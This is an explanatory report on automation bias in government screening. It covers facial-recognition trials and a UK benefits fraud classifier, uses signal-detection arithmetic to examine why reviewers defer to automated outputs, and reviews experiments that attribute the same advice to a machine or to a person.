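# Automation Bias in Government Screening: How Reviewers Correct Machine and Human Errors

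## Government screening and the job of the human reviewer

Government screening means sorting large numbers of people or claims to decide whom officials stop, investigate, refuse or pass. Police forces scan crowds for wanted faces, border agencies compare travellers with their passports, and benefit offices score applications for the risk of fraud. Computers now do much of this sorting, but agencies usually require an official, the reviewer, to confirm or reject the computer's output. They rely on the reviewer to notice when the computer is wrong. Research has only partly established whether reviewers do notice, and whether they catch a computer's mistakes as readily as a colleague's.

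### From input to appeal

Between June and October 2026, police in Western Australia ran the country's first large trial of live facial recognition. The force's public page on the trial, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, describes the process. A camera on or near a marked van captures a passer-by's face. Software turns the face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of people on an alert list, including people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences and missing persons. The comparison produces a similarity score. Only a score above a threshold that police set beforehand produces a flag, an output that marks a person or claim for attention. An officer then weighs the two images, the score and the conditions at the scene, and may speak to the person to confirm who they are. A flag alone is not grounds for arrest. In its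 *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the force promises complaint and review mechanisms for people who think police have treated them wrongly.

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a classifier before it pays, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The classifier learned from past fraudulent claims. *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, reports that it gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. The reviewer approves or rejects the request, and a claimant who disputes a rejection needs someone else to look at it again.

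The officer on the street can check for a mistake within minutes by asking for a name and seeing a driving licence, but the benefit official may have to wait for documents. BBC's *Universal Credit* reported that payment stays on hold until staff have dealt with the referral. In its fairness assessment of the model, DWP counted 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. The delay harms a claimant who needs that money for rent, even when the reviewer eventually decides correctly.

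### Wrong flags and missing flags

Screening can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, someone is wrongly flagged, such as a shopper who resembles a wanted man. In a false negative, the system misses something it should have flagged, as when the wanted man walks past the van or the department pays a fraudulent request that scored just below the threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

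The threshold also affects who is misidentified. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an NEC system for London's Metropolitan Police and found no statistically significant bias at settings of 0.6 and above. At 0.58 and 0.56, it found more false identifications, with slight differences between some demographic groups. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had used 0.55 in ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, before anyone had done this testing.

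False negatives are harder to count. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives two estimates for one British force's software. The National Physical Laboratory found that it identified 89 percent of the people it should have identified, while Cambridge researchers, at one threshold, put the figure at just over half. The estimates differ too much for either to be quoted as a property of the software. In live use, it may be impossible to produce such a figure. The Western Australian system immediately and automatically deletes the data of everyone who does not raise an alert. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also removes the record an auditor would need to count the people the cameras missed. Published error figures for live systems therefore mostly concern false positives.

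The expected number of false positives depends heavily on the kind of search. In one-to-one matching, the system checks a face against one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it checks a face against a whole database, and each entry adds another chance of a false match. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *m*, and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against a list of *L* entries is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*L*. If *m* is one in a million, each innocent passer-by has about a 0.5 percent chance of a false match against a list of 5,000 and about a 39 percent chance against a list of 500,000. Real comparisons are not quite independent, and police can raise the threshold for a longer list, but the arithmetic explains why NEC, the vendor, has advised customers to keep live lists to the tens of thousands or fewer.

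### What the reviewer sees

In the first three months of the Western Australian trial, the cameras scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to police figures in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police reported the errors as 0.0009 percent of all faces, but they were 3.8 percent of alerts. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* rightly argued that the two rates measure different things. The first is the chance that a person walking past the van sets off a false alert. The second is the chance that an alert is wrong, which is the relevant rate for an officer, who sees only alerts. The force's final totals, after 100 deployments, were similar, with nine wrong alerts, or 0.00065 percent of faces and 3.1 percent of alerts. With so few errors, the 3.1 percent figure is imprecise,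 and a standard 95 percent interval around it runs from about 1.6 to 5.8 percent.

The share of wrong alerts also depends on something that has nothing to do with the quality of the software, namely how many listed people walk by. This is the base rate. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the list, *t* the chance that the system flags a listed person and *f* the chance that it flags an unlisted one. Then

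share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

The final Western Australian figures show 283 correct alerts, about one for every 4,900 faces, and nine false ones. If a tenth as many listed people had passed the cameras, there would have been about 28 correct alerts and still nine false ones. Nearly a quarter of all alerts would then have been wrong, although the rate of false alerts per face would have barely changed.

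In an early British deployment, by contrast, more than 90% of alerts were false. South Wales Police received 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*. Biometric Update later reported a higher count of 2,554 incorrect alerts out of 2,632. The force, which had a watchlist of half a million custody images, blamed the errors on poor photographs from other agencies and an old algorithm.

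| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% | Qazinform |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | Western Australia Police Force |
| Essex, 22 deployments | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Biometric Update |
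| Cardiff, 2017 final | not given | 2,470 | 2,297 | not given | 93% | ZDNet |

All these counts depend on police to decide which alerts were wrong. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected that the true error rate in Western Australia will be known only after the 122 people arrested there have been to court. He has a point about police doing the counting, but court outcomes would measure something else, since a court can acquit a person whom the camera identified correctly.

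### Deferring too much and too little

An officer who accepted every alert without looking would have been right about 97 times in 100 in Perth but wrong 93 times in 100 in Cardiff. Agreement with the machine is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people sometimes use the term automation bias for any tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. That definition is too broad for measuring reviewers, because it is sensible to follow advice that is nearly always correct. Under a stricter definition, which requires evidence that the reviewer could have used, automation bias is following an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

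The definition covers two errors that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the benefit official rejects a genuine request because the score was high, though the papers in the file support the claimant. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, an officer beside the van ignores a man whose description was shared at the morning briefing because no alert sounded. A procedure that sends only flagged cases to an official can at best prevent commission errors and does not reduce omission errors.

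Reviewers can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. After an evening like the one in Cardiff, officers might reasonably stop checking alerts with any care, and would then miss the 173 correct ones. If they carried that habit over to a much more accurate system, it would be aversion. An override, a decision that departs from the system's output, can correct an error or introduce one, so a high override rate does not by itself show that review works.

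### One case and its source

Case correction reverses one wrong decision, while system correction repairs the rule, model, data or practice that produces many of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes models of oversight that include a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, and a human "over the loop", who looks at aggregate performance. These roles correspond roughly to case and system correction. An agency can be good at case correction and bad at system correction even if it uses no algorithm.

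The Corruption and Crime Commission (2025), which oversees police in Western Australia, reported that officers arrested a man in January 2023 on a warrant for someone with almost the same name, after a call-taker misspelt his. A magistrate discovered the mistake and released him the next morning, but his photograph stayed on the wanted man's profile for another three months. When he went to the same police station for help in April, an officer arrested him again. This time the officers listened, released him and had the photograph removed.

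Software can keep a source of error in place for much longer. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* reports that police in New South Wales used a face-matching algorithm from 2011 until February 2025 without buying the updates its vendor released. Even if detectives had rejected every bad match in those years, the next search would have run on the same code. The force gave no reason for switching it off, and the article does not show how many mistakes the old version caused. But a single repair to a shared model can stop an error everywhere at once, which is seldom possible when the error comes from the habits of several hundred officials.

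The claim that agencies correct one kind of error "faster" than another is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that reviewers reverse a larger share of wrong outputs or decisions (a higher catch rate), that officials clear a particular person sooner, or that the agency repairs the source of the error sooner. An agency can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a benefit office that eventually releases every wrongly flagged payment has a perfect catch rate, even if its claimants went weeks without money.

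Even the catch rate depends on where it is measured. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and that each led to a conversation with the person concerned, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), which cites The Guardian. By his account, all nine errors passed the image check and were caught only in conversation. Judging the image check therefore requires separate counts of wrong alerts and wrong interventions, which the British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists in separate columns.

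### Three questions and the evidence for them

Blanch also compared an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect, and said that officers would follow a similar procedure in both cases. But officers may still give the two sources different weight. This raises three questions about reviewers: why officials defer to automated outputs, whether they correct machine errors more often or sooner than human ones, and what happens to review when an agency is short of staff and money.

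No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theories of deference can explain why a reviewer might stop checking, but not how often this happens in a given office. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong, so they can calculate the share of errors that participants catch. They can also attribute the same advice to a machine for some participants and to a person for others. But participants often have no backlog of cases and make decisions that affect nobody's rent, and an hour-long session cannot show how long an agency takes to repair a model. Workload studies can vary time pressure but can seldom reproduce the effects of years of thin budgets.

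Agency records cover decisions by real officials but usually lack the correct answer in each case. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP told MPs its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by flagging about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. That figure counts only cases where staff agreed with the model. Without the total number of flags and an independent check of the rejected claimants, it cannot show how many of the 7,000 requests were genuine. Inspectors can find some of the correct answers by reopening a sample of files, but only for the files they choose. Histories of wrongful arrests and failed benefit systems follow an error for years, until its source is repaired, but they exist because somebody discovered the error, so they cannot show how many others went undiscovered. Tests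 of new review procedures can show whether changing the reviewer's task raises the share of errors caught, but not whether the gain lasts after the test, with the usual staff and backlog.

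## Theories of why reviewers defer and which errors last longer

Research on automation offers four main explanations of why reviewers defer: deferring saves effort, a flag may lower the amount of evidence reviewers demand, disagreeing with the system can have bad consequences for them, and the system may be more accurate than they are. Several of these can apply to the same reviewer, but they predict different mistakes, so an agency that misunderstands why its reviewers defer is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

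### Saved effort and attention

Some of the earliest research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues presented pilots with an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75 percent of the pilots followed the advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25 percent made the same error with a traditional checklist.

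Mosier and Skitka attributed such errors to people's tendency to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. An automated cue gives them a substitute for searching and cross-checking. A police officer who sees the word "match" may not compare ears and jawlines, and one who sees no alert may not look at the face at all, so the theory covers both commission and omission errors. Belief in the computer's superiority plays a smaller part in this account. Skitka and colleagues had found that such beliefs strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was in plain view, but they argued that attention and effort matter far more when people have to look for it.

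If they are right, reviewers should open fewer documents when a flag is present and make more errors when the evidence is harder to reach. An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, fits the first prediction. The researchers had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect computer advice raised commission errors by 65.8 percent and omission errors by 33.3 percent compared with no advice. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

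Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention a larger role in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They connected automation bias with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine properly when other tasks compete for attention. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation, since a later review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

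The form of a system's output should also affect how much reviewers defer. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis. A benefits official who reads "reject" has less reason to open the file than one who reads that the claimant's bank account also appears on two other claims.

### A shifted criterion

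A reviewer can also look carefully and still accept too much. Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under uncertainty, separates how well a judge tells two classes apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the judge demands before saying "match" (the criterion). Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of same-person pairs that a reviewer accepts as a match, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer accepts. Then

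d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)].

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means the reviewer is better at telling matches from non-matches. The reviewer leans towards saying "match" when c is negative and away from it when c is positive.

Suppose that a reviewer working without a computer accepts 75 percent of same-person pairs and 25 percent of different-person pairs. Her sensitivity (d′) is 1.35 and her response criterion (c) is 0. When the screen displays "match" above each pair, she accepts weaker evidence, so c falls to −0.5 while d′ stays the same. She now accepts 88 percent of same-person pairs and 43 percent of different-person pairs. A colleague with the same unaided accuracy saves effort by accepting half of the flagged pairs without looking at them and judging the rest as he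 would without the computer. He accepts 87.5 percent of same-person pairs and 62.5 percent of different-person pairs, and his d′ drops to 0.83.

A supervisor could hardly tell these two reviewers apart when the flags are correct. The difference shows only on pairs that the supervisor knows to be wrong, and few agencies have a supply of those. The difference matters because the first reviewer might improve if she saw the label only after judging the pair, while her colleague needs a reason to examine the pair at all. Source-label experiments, which give participants identical advice attributed to different sources, can directly measure a shift in the criterion.

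Trust is the usual explanation for such a shift. Jovchevski and colleagues recount an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. Participants who were told why the aid might err then trusted it more, even though they had also been told that it had made twice as many errors as they had. An agency that explains its system's weaknesses to make staff more careful could likewise lead them to trust the system more.

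### Blame and paperwork

Some officials agree with outputs they do not believe. An override usually carries the reviewer's name and often requires a written reason, whereas agreement takes one click and spreads the responsibility. Suppose that an official would suffer 4 units of blame for an override that proves mistaken, and only 1 unit for having agreed with a system that proves mistaken, and that the override form costs her half a unit of trouble. If *q* is the chance that the system is wrong, she does better by overriding only when

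*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 4 + 0.5,

which means when *q* is above 90 percent. She will approve a refusal that she thinks is probably wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite two cases that resemble this one. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could even lose their licence. The survey covers stated preferences, and neither case includes a count of changed decisions, so they establish a motive but not how much it affects decisions.

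Unlike the explanations from effort and trust, this one predicts that reviewers will officially agree with flags that they would anonymously say looked wrong. They should override more often if they also had to give a written reason for agreeing, or if managers treated a mistaken agreement as seriously as a mistaken override. Training them to recognise automation bias should have very little effect.

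### Warranted reliance

Sometimes the reviewer defers because the system is better at the task. Take another invented example. A system's match calls are wrong 1 percent of the time, and a reviewer judges faces correctly 75 percent of the time, whether or not the system is right. She looks at a flagged pair and sees two different people. In 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 of all flagged pairs, she sees a mismatch because the system is wrong. In 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, she sees one because she is wrong herself. The chance that the system is wrong is therefore

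0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.2475) ≈ 3 percent.

A reviewer who always defers to the system will decide 99 percent of flagged pairs correctly, compared with 75 percent if she overrides it whenever she sees a mismatch. But among 10,000 flagged people, the system misidentifies 100, and a reviewer who always defers approves all 100 errors, so her review protects nobody.

Signal detection theory gives the same result. If a share *p* of flags is correct and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the most accurate criterion is ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′. With a d′ of 1.35 and a *p* of 0.99, the criterion is −3.4, and a reviewer who uses it accepts more than 99 percent of the wrong matches. A large shift in the criterion therefore does not prove that a reviewer is irrational.

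Agencies, however, have good reason to treat the two mistakes differently. On these numbers, a policy of overriding the system discards 33 correct matches for every wrong one it stops, so it makes sense only if a wrong match does more than 33 times as much harm as a discarded correct one. That may well be true when a match leads directly to jail, but it is less plausible when the officer only asks for a driving licence, which is often the better choice anyway. If a second, independent check is right 95 percent of the time and also indicates a mismatch, the chance that the system is wrong rises from 3 to about 37 percent.

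The example is also simpler than real review. Lookalikes who confuse the software probably confuse people as well, and if the reviewer is right about only half of the pairs that the system gets wrong, the 3 percent falls to 2 percent. But some of her doubts are stronger than others. When the system matches a man in his twenties to a recent photograph of a suspect in his sixties, she has far better evidence than a vague impression about noses, and should override the match. *Automation reliability and decision strategy*, which models how people search for information alongside an automated aid, supports this kind of adjustment. A person who disagrees with a recommendation has to decide how best to use it, which involves more than accepting or rejecting it.

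Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe an algorithm as a function of recorded facts such as age and criminal history. A judge has those facts and others that were never recorded, but can also be distracted by irrelevant details such as a defendant's demeanour. The value of an override depends on whether the additional facts or the irrelevant details prompted it. A benefit official who telephones a claimant is in a similar position.

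Not all screening systems are as accurate as the one in the example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six tools that courts use before trial. These tools give a random defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court a higher score than a random defendant who did neither between 64 and 73 percent of the time. Under the normal model above, that corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Superior accuracy is a much weaker reason to defer to such a score than to a very good face matcher. Judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions. That is hard to reconcile with any theory in which deference is automatic, and it suggests that a wish for cover, like the Canadian judges', does not always lead judges to defer.

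### When deference is a bias

Automation bias requires evidence that the reviewer could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as usable if a person with the right expertise for the job, making the best possible effort, could recognise it as contradictory. Evidence that is technically on file but too hard to reach, because of a bad interface or an unreasonable workload, does not count.

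Under this definition, an official who has thirty seconds per file and approves a wrong flag is not biased, because nobody could have found the contradicting letter in that time. An agency could therefore eliminate automation bias, in this sense, by overworking its staff, even though wrongly flagged claimants would be no better off. The definition is still useful for assigning responsibility, since it moves the fault from the official to whoever set the caseload, but the catch rate is a better measure of whether review works.

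Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of bias, in which the reviewer never checks, from a strong form, in which the reviewer sees the contradicting evidence and follows the system anyway. The weak form is close to negligence and fits the theory of saved effort, while the strong form fits the theory of misplaced trust. People who follow a system against their own view may just lack confidence in that view, perhaps reasonably, but the paper argues that this does not excuse a reviewer who has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. In its example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few people in casual work, but he defers to its high-risk label because the system has usually been right.

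The answer is convincing for the loan officer but less so for the paper's main experimental example, in which Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own earlier assessment. The change improved accuracy 29 times and overturned a correct assessment 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. But anyone who follows a good, imperfect adviser will sometimes give up a correct judgement, and chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29. One of the philosophical accounts the paper draws on treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, and by that standard a single mistaken agreement seldom proves bias. The evidence has to come from many decisions and show that reviewers followed the system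 more often than its accuracy and their knowledge of its weaknesses could justify.

### Auditing machines and people

If reviewers let a machine's errors through, someone else may still find the cause and remove it. The best-known argument that this is easier with machines than with people comes from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. His *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. For the first, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing fictitious CVs to employers and found that applicants with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls for interview. The result was an average, so it did not show which firms discriminated, and nobody knew how to change the minds of so many hiring managers.

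The second study examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. Its developers had used past spending as a measure of sickness. Because society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs. Correcting this would more than double the number of black patients who received help. The researchers found the problem by statistically analyzing the algorithm's outputs. Both they and the manufacturer built a prototype that would fix it.

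*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which Mullainathan co-wrote, gives a more careful version of the argument, focused more on detecting discrimination than on repairing it. The paper separates the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, the procedure that builds the screener from past data and a chosen goal. An auditor can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the screener, or check what goal and data the trainer used. A hiring manager's answers to such questions are unreliable, because people lie about their reasons and often do not know them. The paper adds that if a person makes the final decision, good records show exactly where that person overrode the algorithm. The same records could therefore be used to audit the reviewers.

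Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai also argue that machines should be compared with officials as they really are. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, they list fatigue, faulty memory, groupthink and prejudice among the defects in human decisions, and cite the tens of millions of tax returns that the American tax authority had yet to process in early 2022. They say agencies should first check that the task has a clear goal and up-to-date data, then show that the system improves on the existing process, rather than trust machines on principle.

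All of these authors attach conditions on which much of their argument depends. Kleinberg and colleagues would require developers to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, for outsiders to examine. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan taught, reports that the researchers expect resistance because storage is expensive and companies guard their methods. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States did not have the regulation his argument needed. Even an algorithm that is easy to audit can run for a long time if nobody with access audits it. The health algorithm in his own example had affected roughly a hundred million people by the time his team published its audit.

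Opacity makes this worse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one has to run an algorithm, not just read its code, to determine what it will do. A researcher with the data can do that, but a benefit official who sees only a score cannot, and neither can the claimant. Auditors also may not be able to repair the bias they find. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. In the health case, a better measure of sickness would correct the selection of patients but not the unequal spending that had distorted the data.

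Human decisions may be easier to audit than Mullainathan suggests. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single method for estimating unjustified disparities in both kinds of decision. It flags a process that favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. If the method works on ordinary agency records, it makes human bias less hard to detect relative to machine bias, but no easier to correct, because an agency that learns its officials are biased still has to change the officials.

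### Complaints as evidence

An agency without auditors learns of errors mostly through complaints, and officials' trust in the system affects how they read them. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's refusals are wrong, and that half of the people wrongly refused complain, as do a tenth of those rightly refused. Then only about 5 percent of complaints are justified (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.099)), so an official who dismisses any given complaint will usually be right.

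If a fault then raises the share of wrong refusals to 10 percent without anyone noticing, the chance that a complaint is justified rises to 36 percent. An official who still believes in the old error rate will continue to assume that each complaint has a 5 percent chance of being justified. The fault is easier to see in the total number of complaints, which rises by about a third, from 10.4 to 14 percent of refusals. Someone who counts complaints can therefore discover a fault that the people who answer them miss. Nobody will see the rise if the agency closes each disbelieved complaint without recording it.

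The reviewer in the earlier face-matching example has the same difficulty. If the share of the system's match calls that are wrong rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the chance that a mismatch she sees is genuine rises from one in 34 to one in four. Deferring to the system was reasonable last month but now lets many errors through, even though nothing on her screen has changed. She needs an independent report of the error rate because she cannot learn it from her own agreement with the system.

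### What remains after review

A low catch rate does not necessarily mean that more errors survive. The number of wrong decisions left standing is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *r*),

where *N* is the number of cases, *e* the share that the official or machine gets wrong at first and *r* the reviewers' catch rate. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 100,000 cases.

| Who decides first | Wrong at first | Reviewers catch | Still wrong |
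|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, 5% error rate, 30% caught | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Machine, 3% error rate, 10% caught | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Machine after a repair halves its error rate | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Machine with an unnoticed fault, 10% error rate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Officials, with one office in ten misreading a rule and making 10% errors | 5,500 | 1,650 | 3,850 |

In the first two rows, the machine leaves 800 fewer people with a wrong decision, even though reviewers catch human errors three times as often as machine errors. An agency that compared only catch rates would therefore choose the worse process. The machine would still leave fewer people with a wrong decision if the agency stopped reviewing machine decisions.

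The repair supports Mullainathan's position. To reduce the remaining errors to 1,350 without lowering the officials' error rate, the agency would have to raise the catch rate from 30 to 73 percent. Training seems unlikely to achieve this, whereas changing one variable in a model can plausibly halve an error rate.

The fault supports the critics because it leaves 9,000 wrong decisions. Reviewers would have to catch 65 percent of the machine's errors, instead of 10, to match the officials' original 3,500. Scale matters here, as the last row shows, because a fault in a shared system affects claimants at every office, while a rule that one office misreads harms only its own claimants. NASA's lecture slides on automation failure describe a similar trade-off, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Officials can also all make the same mistake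 if headquarters issues a bad instruction, but an error is more likely to reach every office through a shared system.

Which side is right depends on how long the fault lasts. If the machine works normally at first and then develops the fault, it loses its advantage once the fault has run for about 12,700 of the 100,000 cases, or a little over six weeks in an agency that decides 100,000 cases a year. The best-known failed benefit systems ran for far longer before anyone repaired them.

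Repairing the system also does nothing for people it has already refused. If the agency kept the inputs, it could run the corrected version on old cases and list the decisions that change. It has no comparable way to rerun the decisions of several hundred officials, so past machine errors would be easier to find. But the agency must also be willing to reopen the cases, which may cost more than the repair.

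The totals also do not show how errors fall on individuals. If three officials judge the same claimant independently, each with a 5 percent chance of error, all three will be wrong about one time in 8,000. A machine given the same data will repeat its mistake each time, so a claimant it wrongly refuses gains nothing by applying again. This comparison somewhat overstates the officials' advantage, because their judgments are seldom independent once they share a file, as the second mistaken arrest of the same man in Western Australia showed.

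## Experiments that attribute the same advice to a machine or a person

Source-label experiments are the most direct test of whether people treat a machine's errors differently from a person's. The advice is identical apart from its stated source, so any difference beyond chance comes from the label. So far, participants have corrected machine errors less fully than human ones in one comparison and followed the machine less often than the person in another. In most of the other comparisons, the label made no detectable difference.

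In a working agency, software and officials make different mistakes, and reviewers may catch more of one kind because it is easier to see. A source-label experiment removes that difference. It can show whether reviewers go easier on an error because they think a machine made it, but not whether they catch more of a real system's errors than of their colleagues'.

### How a label changes a judgement

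Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They excluded 33 who gave wrong answers about easy pairs of celebrities, which left 343. Each volunteer judged the same 12 difficult pairs on paper, without a time limit, on a seven-point scale of certainty. A control group of 120 saw only the faces. Another 120 read that a human had already reviewed each pair, and 103 read that a computer had. Both of these groups saw each pair labelled either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. For each pair, half of the volunteers in these groups saw the correct label and half saw the wrong one.

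The table shows how often volunteers answered "same person" with at least some confidence. It combines the computer and human groups. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.26 | 0.05 |
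| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.37 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, z(0.72) is 0.583 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so

d′ = 0.583 + 0.674 = 1.26

c = −½(0.583 − 0.674) = 0.05.

For the "different people" label, z(0.66) is 0.412 and z(0.17) is −0.954, so

d′ = 0.412 + 0.954 = 1.37

c = −½(0.412 − 0.954) = 0.27.

The researchers' own values, calculated from unrounded data, differ from these by no more than 0.02. The criterion moved by about 0.22 between the two labels, and its 95 percent intervals do not overlap. Volunteers needed less evidence to accept a match when the label read "same person". Sensitivity was slightly lower with that label, but its intervals overlap widely. For people near the middle of the scale, the shift was a full step, from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

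Fysh and Bindemann, who had run an earlier experiment of this kind, suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues reject this explanation because inattention should lower sensitivity, and they detected no drop. Their data rule out widespread inattention. If volunteers had accepted half of the pairs labelled "same person" without looking, d′ would have fallen by about 0.6. But the data are consistent with a little inattention. If volunteers had accepted 7 percent of those pairs without looking and judged the rest as the control group did, they would have accepted 72 percent of same-person pairs and 25 percent of different-person pairs, which are the observed rates.

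Wrong "same person" labels modestly increased the number of errors volunteers missed. Volunteers rejected 75 percent of the wrongly labeled pairs, while the control group, which saw the same pairs without labels, rejected 81 percent. The label therefore accounts for about six of the 25 misses per hundred wrong matches, and the difficulty of the task accounts for the other 19.

The source of the label made almost no difference. Changing it from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers believed a computer had decided and by 8.3 points when they believed a human had. Yet 18 percent of those asked about humans said they did not trust a person to identify someone, while 8 percent of those asked about computers said they did not trust a computer to do so. An agency therefore cannot assume that having an official make the initial decision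 avoids the problem, because a colleague's verdict also influences the next reviewer.

The experiment was too small to show that the two sources have equal influence. Judging from the published test statistics, the margin of error on the 0.4-point difference is about nine points in either direction. Howard and colleagues could easily have missed the difference even if the computer label had twice the influence of the human one.

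### Harsh and lenient errors

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found a difference between the sources only when the error disadvantaged the student. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work in the teacher's own subject and said that either a colleague or an AI system had given it 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the work had either four of five answers correct and deserved 8, or one correct and deserved 2. A checklist showed which answers were right, and the teachers entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

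Each original mark was three points away from the correct one. When it was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were still off by an average of 1.38 points if they believed that a colleague had given the original and 1.58 points if they believed that an AI had. They corrected 54 percent of the error for the colleague and 47 percent for the AI.

The paper's headline figure of 22 percent compares the gaps that remained once teachers had revised the marks. After adjusting for age, experience, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 points between the two labels (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22 percent of the gap under the human label. The raw difference of 0.20 points is 14 percent of that gap. The headline figure does not mean that teachers missed 22 percent more errors, because a teacher who raised the mark from 5 to 7 had noticed the mistake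 and still left a gap of one point. Part of the gap may not be error, since some teachers may have departed from the checklist on purpose. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they mark.

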